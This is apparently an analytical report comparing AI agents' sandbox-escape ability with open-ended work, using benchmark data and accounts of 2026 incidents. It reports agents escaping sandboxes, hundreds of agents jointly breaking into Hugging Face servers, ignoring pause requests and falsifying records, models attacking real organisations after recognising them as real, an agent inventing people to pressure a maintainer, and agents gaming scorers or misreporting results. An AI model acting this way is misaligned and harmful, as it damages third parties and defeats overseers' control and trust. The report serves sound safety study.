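In some of those sessions, the agent might have succeeded without the intervention. However, OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are more common in open-ended work. The record therefore mostly covers tasks with a recognisable right answer, and people still stepped in often. They also kept the high-level planning for themselves, and it made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

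Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said in The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He was speaking about his employer's product. His remark is compatible with GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the detector question, because an intern usually works on a task that someone more senior has chosen and defined, and can ask that person for help when problems arise.

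Claude writes about 80% of the code at Anthropic, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The 80% figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, and if people must still check most of it, the agents are not working unsupervised.

Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because research also needs computing power. Anthropic also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had reliably carried it out.

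In a survey of 18 people at Anthropic, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months' work on the software around it. Its main reported weaknesses included managing an ambiguous, week-long task. Anthropic may have had some incentive to emphasise weaknesses, because it was deciding at the time whether the model had reached a threshold in its safety policy. But the outside testers had found similar weaknesses.

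### Judgement, memory and asking for help

Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded one unusually fast result as a new best. This was worthless as engineering because the extra experiments hadn't made the program any faster. An agent with this habit could still do well at escaping a sandbox, where one lucky attempt is enough.

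In another session, Mythos Preview wrongly reported that a training run had finished because it had confused the target with the progress so far. Mistakes about the state of the work become more likely as a job gets longer. The two research agents acknowledged their instructions about how long to explore but later ignored them, and both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to condense earlier text, and details are lost.

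A bug in OpenClaw, the harness, contributed to the research agents' lapses. It caused one agent's session to restart 14 times and the other's 5 times, and the agents lost some of what they had learned with each restart. Kirgis and colleagues don't think the restarts affected the results much, since the two papers failed in similar ways despite the different numbers of restarts.

Most successful escapes in the first SandboxEscapeBench tests were so short that an agent had little chance to lose track of its work. The Zero Energy runs were much longer, yet the Astra models almost never failed. Newer models may therefore have become much better at keeping track of their work, at least when the goal stays fixed and the agent can tell how close it is to reaching it.

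It may be harder to teach an agent when to ask for help. In the app trial, the same agent asked for the login details it had lost, but invented a phone number it could have requested. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged this, because they had told the agent that avoidable requests would count against it. An employer who wants to be left alone might easily give the same instruction. Asking about everything would save the user little time, but an agent that never asks will sometimes make things up or do something the user would have forbidden.

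This weakness affects both capabilities. When an agent reaches a barrier during a task, it should often stop and ask whether it may go further. If it finds a way around the barrier instead, it may have escaped its sandbox. Escaping without being told to can require considerable technical skill, but it is also evidence that the agent isn't ready to work unsupervised.

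## Escapes that happened in 2026 and how much independent work each involved

SandboxEscapeBench ends each attempt once the agent has read one file on the host, so it doesn't measure what an agent would do after getting out. Developers' logs from real incidents show some of what agents did next. The table compares five incidents from 2026. The Hugging Face case is the only one where agents clearly got through a working barrier without instructions and then kept going for days.

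| Case | Told to escape? | State of the barrier | Who set the goal | Duration | What the agents achieved | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Mythos Preview (reported in April) | Yes | Working | Anthropic | Unclear | Reached the internet and emailed a researcher | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face (July) | No | Working, with flaws nobody knew about | OpenAI set the test; the agents chose the attack | Several days | Ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face shut out the rest |
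| Claude models and three organisations (from April) | No | Open by mistake | Anthropic and its testing partner | Unclear | Broke into three organisations' systems | One model stopped itself; Anthropic found the other runs later |
| AISI's cyber test (July) | No | Internet access allowed on purpose | AISI set the challenge; the agents chose to target real people | Four days, across ten runs | 19 unsanctioned actions; the most serious attempts failed | AISI |
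| OpenAI's training run (20 September) | No | Working, but the agent got past it | OpenAI | 2.5 hours | Reached the internet | OpenAI |

### One escape on request and one without

Mythos Preview escaped on Anthropic's instructions but did not reach its own weights or the company's internal systems, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. The escape therefore brought it hardly any closer to copying itself. It is good evidence that the model could get through a barrier, but weak evidence about longer work, because a person chose the goal and an instruction to break out has a clear end point.

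In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox without being asked to, as Stan (2026) describes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Press Trust of India reported that month that the agent had sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the agent, which is better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than about how much useful work the agent could have done.

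### Barriers that were already open

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

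The models had no barrier to get past, and Anthropic says they used only basic techniques against the organisations. The incidents are slightly better evidence about independent work than about escaping, because the models had to handle situations their testers had not planned.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company instead, gaining access to several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually identified the company as real but continued the attack. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into the third organisation, then identified its target as real and stopped.

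Mythos 5 overcame several obstacles to publish the software. It abandoned approaches that failed and found one that worked, a kind of recovery that long work requires. However, it had noted early in the run that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack. It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated and never reconsidered, even when outside systems began installing the software. The two agents that wrote failed research papers had a similar weakness. They could fix a broken experiment but didn't go back to a bad early decision.

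Meta and Google have also had comparable incidents. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had breached another company during a test. Irregular had mistakenly given the model internet access, and Meta said no sandbox escape was involved. Google also traced its incident to a misconfigured test.

### Sustained activity without an escape

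AISI's July test is a useful contrast because the agents never escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, with seven models and with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, apparently in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

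In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it made its earlier activity look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI ended every run within about an hour of that run's first security alert.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) summarises a later review by Anthropic. The company found it "very difficult" to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had begun, even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers.

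Of the five cases, this one comes closest to the part of open-ended work that depends on other people. The agent needed a stranger to approve its code, and the stranger refused. That is weak evidence that agents are bad at persuasion, because AISI thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances. The case is more useful as evidence that escape and sustained activity are separate. Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned plan at length without breaking out of anything, so a model that has never escaped may still be able to work for a long time.

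### What happened at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack grew out of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July. Each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox without internet access, and some had budgets large enough to run for days.

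The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and the records of about 1,300 runs. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

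| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
| 9 July, morning | Another agent with a larger budget starts to coordinate the work |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent gains access to existing Hugging Face accounts |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent obtains data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, afternoon | Agents begin to run their own code on the servers |
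| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems |

The agents ran code on 41 production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines. Between 13 and 19 July, agents targeted OpenAI's internal network and took over a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

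Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". This goes further than OpenAI's account, which describes full access to one cluster and no effect on customer data or products. Wijk and colleagues could not determine which account is right because OpenAI had limited their investigation to events up to 13 July.

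### Days of work without human direction

The agents kept extending their access for about 40 hours, from when they first got into Hugging Face accounts until most of them stopped, and no person told them what to do next. The agent that first got into the accounts also obtained the first data from the servers 19 hours later, so it was still making progress after the equivalent of more than two ordinary working days.

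The agents also divided the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Agents built shared tools, agreed on who could change which system, and later began signing messages so others could verify the sender. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

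This is the best evidence so far for the rival claim that a model able to escape can already do much longer work. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run.

But the coordination was often poor. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another posted under the wrong name by accident and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents also ignored requests to pause and interfered with each other's work. When Hugging Face cut off their access, at least one agent mistook this for an overloaded service and decided to wait. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

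A large group can also finish a long chain of steps even if no single agent is reliable. If 700 agents each have an independent 1% chance of completing a step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. If the first agent to succeed at each step shares its result with the rest, the group completes a chain of 20 such steps about 98% of the time. A single agent with one try at each step would almost never finish. These numbers are illustrative, and agents that nearly all run on the same model are probably less independent than this assumes.

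This method suits a break-in, because an agent that gets into a server can give others the same access. It would work less well for research, where someone would still have to decide which of 700 proposed explanations was right. The attack therefore shows that a large group of agents can do long work, but it is weaker evidence that any one of them could be trusted with a long job.

### A narrow goal and a mistaken belief

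The agents wanted a passing score on ExploitGym, a goal that a program could check. Many of their tasks were impossible as written. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. ExploitGym's developers included impossible tasks by accident, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited.

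Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted the flags they produced. The agents believed it would also check whether they had used the specified weakness, because they had read about such a check in the paper that introduced ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version left it out.

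The agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about how the check worked, and found nothing useful. OpenAI says none of this improved the agents' scores.

The agents' successes and failures follow the same pattern as in the research trials. The agents made rapid progress at entering systems, where they could tell immediately whether they had succeeded. They got almost no feedback on what the scorer required, and they built several large projects on a false assumption about it. The assumption came from a reasonable reading of the paper, and it was hard to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. A human team might have made the same mistake, but it would probably have asked OpenAI, or reported that the task was impossible, before breaking into another company.

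The setting also made the attack more likely. The agents were assigned to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. It also left out the instructions and monitoring that it applies to its public products. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The test measured propensity, so it doesn't show that the models would be less able to carry out the attack if they tried.

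The research model may also have had practice. OpenAI says it trained the model during a period when agents had already found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Over one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems, and the training rewarded this behaviour. Some of the model's apparent general resourcefulness in July could therefore be a narrower skill learned in training, which would make the attack weaker evidence of how well the model would do work that its training had not covered.

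A small minority of agents declined to take part because they judged the attack unethical or outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it, many after noting that it was out of scope.

### The same model as attacker and investigator

The investigation itself included an unplanned trial of open-ended work. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read in six days, with many records running to millions of tokens each. They therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents had to find out what had happened and decide what mattered, which is a long and loosely specified job.

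The investigators found the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that often failed to highlight the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without the agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing.

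This comparison is unusually direct because agents based on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in both the attack and its analysis. It supports the claim that success at escape is little evidence of judgement on vaguer work. The support is weaker because Sol did not lead the attack. Its agents were only about 5% of the attackers and could build on what the others had found. The investigators also think better instructions might have partly solved the problems with the analysis.

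The agents' weaknesses as analysts also affect the evidence about the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents' summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the message board, and attackers had falsified parts of about 7% of them, although the investigators saw only small tests of falsification. The main outcomes are much better established than the details of who organised what, because Hugging Face and OpenAI confirmed those outcomes from their own systems.

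### What incident reports cannot show

To calculate how often agents succeed at escaping, we would need to know how often they try. OpenAI mentions that its agents made various unsuccessful attempts to break into systems, but gives no total. We can set only a rough limit on participation from the investigators' figures. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, then no more than about 6% of them used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. Those percentages don't show how many of the others looked for a way out and failed.

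Anthropic and AISI do give totals. Anthropic found one breach in about every 23,500 runs, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one in five of its runs in AISI's test. The two figures count different things, and AISI's comes from a single hard challenge in which errors in the instructions sometimes led the agent to think it had no permitted way to succeed. Neither is an estimate of how often agents misbehave in general. The difference mostly shows how much the rate can depend on the task and set-up.

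It is also hard to tell how typical the published cases are, because an incident becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it. The two breached organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Writing in *AI* in September, Parekh (2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them.

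Later disclosures suggest that many of these episodes were smaller than the July attack on Hugging Face and did not involve an escape. In October, according to the Associated Press, Anthropic said that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while carrying out example tasks. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The Hugging Face attack is probably close to the extreme for scale and duration, so it does not show what agents usually do.

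The companies also control much of what outsiders can learn. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only a short period. The scope excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, which could take weeks or months, should answer the last two questions, among others. Anthropic has given METR wider access to investigate Anthropic's own three breaches, under an initial eight-week agreement.

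Even a complete inquiry would only establish what the agents did with the goal they had. Nobody has reported giving OpenAI's research model an app to publish or a research question to answer, and after the incident the company deactivated the model, encrypted it and withdrew it from its own researchers. Researchers could still run a similar comparison with other models by giving several hundred agents an open research question, with the same budgets and the freedom to share results, and asking experts to grade the answer. If the group did much better than a single agent, the organisation seen in July would be stronger evidence of general autonomy. If it produced hundreds of weak papers and couldn't pick out a good one, the July attack would look more like a product of its narrow goal.

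## Measuring the gap on a common scale

Escape tests give a success rate, METR's suite gives a number of hours, and job benchmarks give the share of jobs done well enough that somebody would accept the work. To measure the gap between the two abilities, we have to convert these results to one unit, and every available unit depends on an assumption. If we use human time, we assume that an hour of a security specialist's work is about as hard as an hour of a programmer's. If we use distance from trend, we assume that each ability would otherwise have kept improving at its old rate. If we use rankings, we assume that all the models tried equally hard, and if we use calendar dates, we assume that the tests had equally high standards.

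### How long the work takes a person

METR's curve predicts how often a model will succeed at a software task of any length. We can use it to estimate how a model would do at escape tasks if they were ordinary software tasks of the same length. Claude Opus 4.5 is a good test case because it has results for both kinds of task. On METR's original suite, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

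METR's formula makes the odds of success (h / t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the human time. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so

(289 / 27)^β = 4, which gives β = log 4 / log 10.7 ≈ 0.585

For a 30-minute task, the odds of success are (289 / 30)^0.585, or about 3.8 to 1, which is a 79% chance. For a two-hour task, they are about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. The table applies the same formula to the 18 tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, using the expert's time estimates from Marchand and colleagues.

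| Estimated expert time | Escape tasks | Success rate METR's curve predicts | Opus 4.5's success rate at escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes or less | 5 | At least 88% | 100% |
| 20 to 30 minutes | 3 | 80% | 67% |
| 30 minutes to 1 hour | 4 | 74% | 0% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 6 | 67% | 37% |

On the 13 tasks that take more than ten minutes, the curve predicts a 72% success rate, but Opus 4.5 achieved 32%. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Even if we treat each task as a single draw, a model with a 72% chance on each would solve five or fewer of the 13 only about 1% of the time. GPT-5 has a similar gap. Its original horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes predict 67% on those tasks, but it achieved 29%.

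By this measure, sandbox escape lagged behind software work in late 2025, the opposite of what people usually infer from the headlines. But the software tasks were well specified, so the comparison doesn't show that escape lagged behind open-ended work.

The human times are the biggest weakness of this calculation. One specialist estimated the escape times, assuming a fairly direct route by someone who already knew the field. METR's times mostly come from timing people who were new to the project they worked on, and METR thinks they probably overestimate what an expert would need in everyday work. A one-hour escape task is therefore likely to be harder than a one-hour METR task.

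The gap would close completely if METR's contractors took almost 20 times as long as the specialist. That exceeds Naam's upper limit of a tenfold difference between field experts and general programmers. But a tenfold correction would lower the prediction to 41%, and with only 13 tasks, chance could easily explain the remaining gap. The original gap may therefore come mostly from whom the researchers had in mind when they wrote down the times.

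Peters (2025) had a similar problem in a study of hacking tasks. Many of his human times came from competitions, where the recorded time is the fastest team's. When a reader pointed this out, Peters agreed it could be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

A later study by Lyptus Research followed METR's method and included tests with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on security tasks that would take an expert about three hours. METR's estimate for the same model on software tasks was about 12 hours. This is better evidence that hacking lagged behind programming in early 2026, although Lyptus allowed only two million tokens per task.

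Token limits strongly affect these comparisons. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models improved by a roughly constant amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from a suite of shorter, self-contained cyber tasks, six of which take an expert over eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of those six with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and always solved all six without the limit. Opus 4.5 had 2.5 million tokens for each escape attempt, while METR checks whether a model had enough tokens to do its tasks, so the limit probably made escape look harder than it was.

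We can repeat the calculation for Claude Mythos Preview, which had 100 million tokens. Its time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80% predict a 94% success rate on the 13 longer escape tasks, but its actual rate was 78%. That gap is 16 percentage points, down from 40 for Opus 4.5. Most of the narrowing occurs because both rates are closer to 100%. The predicted odds of success were 5.5 times the actual odds for Opus 4.5 and still 4.4 times for Mythos Preview. The gap disappears if we leave out the attempts in which Mythos Preview crashed its sandbox.

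AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks, which covers more than escapes, suggests that the order may have reversed by then. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Based on METR's curve, it would have about a 67% chance of solving an eight-hour software task. At that rate, it would solve all six tasks in a set less than one time in ten. However, six tasks is a very small sample, and AISI had few measured human times for them.

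### Months ahead of trend

Another approach compares each model with its predecessors instead of using human completion times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score, the Cyber-ECI. On this score, the version of Mythos Preview released to partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

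A lead of this kind doesn't measure a model's level of ability. A model could be seven months ahead of the cyber trend and still be worse at hacking than at programming, if earlier models had been much worse at hacking. The lead becomes useful when we compare it with the same model's lead in general ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score for general ability. Epoch AI calculates the score from many benchmarks and fits a curve for each benchmark that converts an index score into an expected result on that benchmark. Anthropic calculates its own version from public and internal benchmarks. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which is a lead of about 5 months.

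Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough estimate for GPT-5.5. A line through the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rises by about 0.9 points a month. GPT-5.5 scores about one point above that line, which puts it roughly one month ahead of the trend.

| Model | Lead on cyber benchmarks | Lead in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 months (3 to 13) | About 5 months, on Anthropic's index |
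| GPT-5.5 | 3 months (1 to 5) | About 1 month, from OpenAI's previous models |

Both models seem to have gained about two months more in cybersecurity than in general ability, but the uncertainty is much larger than that difference. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5's general score spans almost ten points, and both general trends include only one company's models. Still, most of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity also appeared in general ability, which counts against the idea that it was mainly a cybersecurity specialist.

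The cyber score also leaves out part of what an escape requires. Most of its benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a weakness rather than find one, and none is an escape test like SandboxEscapeBench. Epoch AI looked for evidence of models' ability to find weaknesses in vulnerability reports. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search for vulnerabilities, so more searching could explain much of the rise.

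The comparison also depends on the model version. An early version of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5 on the cyber benchmarks, and the April version had the large lead. METR's published horizon is for an early version, so comparing it with the April cyber results makes hacking look further ahead than it was.

Growth rates allow a comparison over a longer period. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task at which the best models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. At those rates, the length would grow 5.9-fold in a year for cyber tasks and 7.2-fold for software tasks. The two rates are too close to tell apart, because leaving out a single model can move AISI's estimate anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 months. In November 2025, AISI's estimate was 8 months. Lyptus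 put the doubling time for hacking at 5.7 months since 2024.

None of this suggests that hacking ability was improving faster than programming ability before April 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly beat AISI's trend, while including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time on METR's tasks only from 4.2 months to 4. The two abilities may have begun to diverge then, but both suites ran short of hard tasks at about the same time. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so neither scale can show what happened next.

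### Do better models escape more often?

If escape mostly reflects general ability, models with higher ECI scores should usually escape more often. The table lists 11 models with scores from both Epoch AI and Marchand et al.

| Model | Token limit for escape | ECI | Escape success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 158.6 | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 157.9 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 155.6 | 66% |
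| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 153.8 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 150.0 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 149.6 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 146.9 | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.5 million | 145.8 | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 142.9 | 18% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.5 million | 140.9 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 140.6 | 16% |

Among the eight models with the lower token limit, the model with the higher ECI also escaped more often in 22 of the 28 possible pairs (79%). This is close to the 80% that the correlations between ordinary benchmarks implied, although those correlations concerned other tests. The rank correlation is 0.71, but with eight models its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.95. Even that interval is too narrow, because the models come from only two companies and several are different-sized versions of the same model.

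GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the disagreement, and the rank correlation rises to 0.93 without it. It scored almost four points higher than GPT-5 on the general index but escaped about half as often. A curve fitted to the other seven models predicts an escape rate of about 70% for GPT-5.2, compared with the actual 27%, though this extrapolates beyond the strongest of the seven.

Refusals alone probably don't explain the difference. All of GPT-5's successes above level 2 came from three tasks, on which it succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. GPT-5.2 failed all 15 of its attempts at the same tasks. It appeared to refuse in about 46% of its attempts across the benchmark. If those refusals had been spread randomly and it had otherwise matched GPT-5, it would have succeeded in about half of the 15 attempts, and the chance of failing all 15 would be far below 1%. Refusals could explain the result only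 if they were concentrated on those three tasks.

Early stopping could explain much more. Suppose GPT-5.2 had continued in the 92% of its failures where it gave up early, and had then succeeded as often as GPT-5 did at the same level. Its score would have risen from 27% to about 48%, almost exactly GPT-5's. Early stopping could therefore account for the difference, but this calculation assumes that GPT-5.2 was as able as GPT-5.

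GPT-5.2 regularly stopped after 20 to 30 commands and declared the task impossible or beyond its capabilities, and the logs don't show why. The test software then prompted it to continue, hundreds of times in some attempts, with little effect. GPT-5.2 might have been able to escape but learned to avoid hacking, or it might have run out of approaches to try. Marchand and colleagues gave hints about the weakness only to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Giving GPT-5.2 the same hints would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had merely run out of approaches should do much better with them.

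The settings may also have been unequal. Marchand and colleagues left each model at its default settings, including how much it reasons before acting, while Epoch AI's data for GPT-5.2 include runs at very high reasoning effort. If GPT-5.2 reasons less by default than GPT-5 does, the comparison would be unfair for a reason unrelated to willingness.

The models with the higher token limit add little information. Their ECI scores span three points, but their escape scores are nearly the same. Many of their failures were crashes, so the escape scores partly reflect how carefully each model treated its sandbox, which a general index like ECI may not measure.

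### How many months separate them

The most direct way to express the gap is to compare the dates when models reached the same standard at escape and at open-ended work. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to solve every task in SandboxEscapeBench at least once and the first to succeed on more than 80% of attempts. By November, no model had come close to 80% on the whole-job benchmarks described so far, and the best score on GDPx was 12%.

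Those results give a lag of at least seven months, but other reasonable choices give very different answers.

| Kind of work | Standard | Escape reached it | The work reached it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding job of several weeks with a precise goal | One success; for escape, one on every task | April 2026 | February 2026 | Minus 2 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 50% of attempts | November 2025 | Early 2027, if progress continues | About 14 months |
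| OpenAI's research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 84% of attempts | April 2026 | Late 2027, if progress continues | About 19 months |
| Professional jobs in GDPx | 50% | November 2025 | Not by November 2026 | At least 12 months |

The coding job comes from MirrorCode, a suite of long programming tasks from METR and Epoch AI. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* cites a result in which Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. Epoch AI believes this would take a human engineer weeks. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, so if long work with a precise goal counts as open-ended, open-ended work came first. The stricter definition used here excludes this job because its goal was precise.

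The dates for OpenAI's tasks are extrapolations from success rates of 13% in March 2026 and 35% in October. If the log-odds of success keep rising at the same rate, the company's agents will reach 50% in early 2027 and 84% late that year. Two points can't establish a trend. Many of OpenAI's tasks are also fairly well specified, so the lag could be longer for vaguer work.

Reaching a high success rate can also take much longer than the first results suggest. Marchand and colleagues note that scores on Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, rose from about 10% to 82% in roughly 18 months. If GDPx scores followed the same path from 12%, they would pass 80% in spring 2028, about two years after sandbox escape scores did. Escape scores rose from 52% to 84% in under five months, although the later tests allowed far more tokens.

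Small changes to the escape standard can also shift the date from which we measure the gap. GPT-5 scored 50% in the first published results and 49% in the fuller ones, so models reached 50% in August 2025 by the first results and in November 2025 by the fuller ones. The date would be much later if the standard required a model to break through strong security that has no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI announced the first solutions to Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, only in December 2026.

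A negative lag and a lag of two years are therefore both defensible, because they are answers to different questions. The longer estimates are more relevant to somebody who wants to know when agents will do a vague job reliably. They are also the least certain, because nobody has yet seen agents reach that point.

### A study with matched tasks

In all the comparisons above, the escape tests and job benchmarks differ in subject, length, budget and grading, so we can't tell which difference produces the gap. A better study would vary subject and grading separately while holding length and budget constant.

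The study would need four groups of tasks. The first would be sandboxes to escape from, and the second would be software repairs that a program can check. The third would be security work that takes judgement, such as deciding which of a company's weaknesses matter most and defending that ranking to experts. The fourth would be research questions or designs with loose goals. Each group would include tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours. The researchers would time both specialists and skilled newcomers on every task, because the choice of whose times to use could explain most of Opus 4.5's apparent weakness at escape.

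They could then fit one equation to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log t − c × J − s × S

Here p is the chance of success per attempt, t is the time the task takes a human, and a is the model's general ability. J is 1 if people have to judge the result and 0 if a program can check it. S is 1 for security tasks and 0 for others. If c were large and s close to zero, models would be good at escape because it is easy to check, and an escape would be as informative as success on any other checkable task of the same length. If s were strongly negative, models would have a special advantage at security, and an escape would be poor evidence even about ordinary programming.

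The researchers should test every model at the same set of token limits. Marchand and colleagues found that one long attempt suits some escape tasks while many short attempts suit others, so a single limit could favour either kind. The researchers would also need to keep each model's exact version and reasoning setting fixed. They should count refusals, early stops and crashes separately from other failures. Each group of tasks should include some impossible ones, and an agent should get credit for stopping and reporting the problem.

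Experts would grade the judgement tasks without knowing whether a person or an agent had done the work. This matters because graders often reject human work too. If they accepted only 60% of skilled people's work, a model that scored 50% would be close to human performance.

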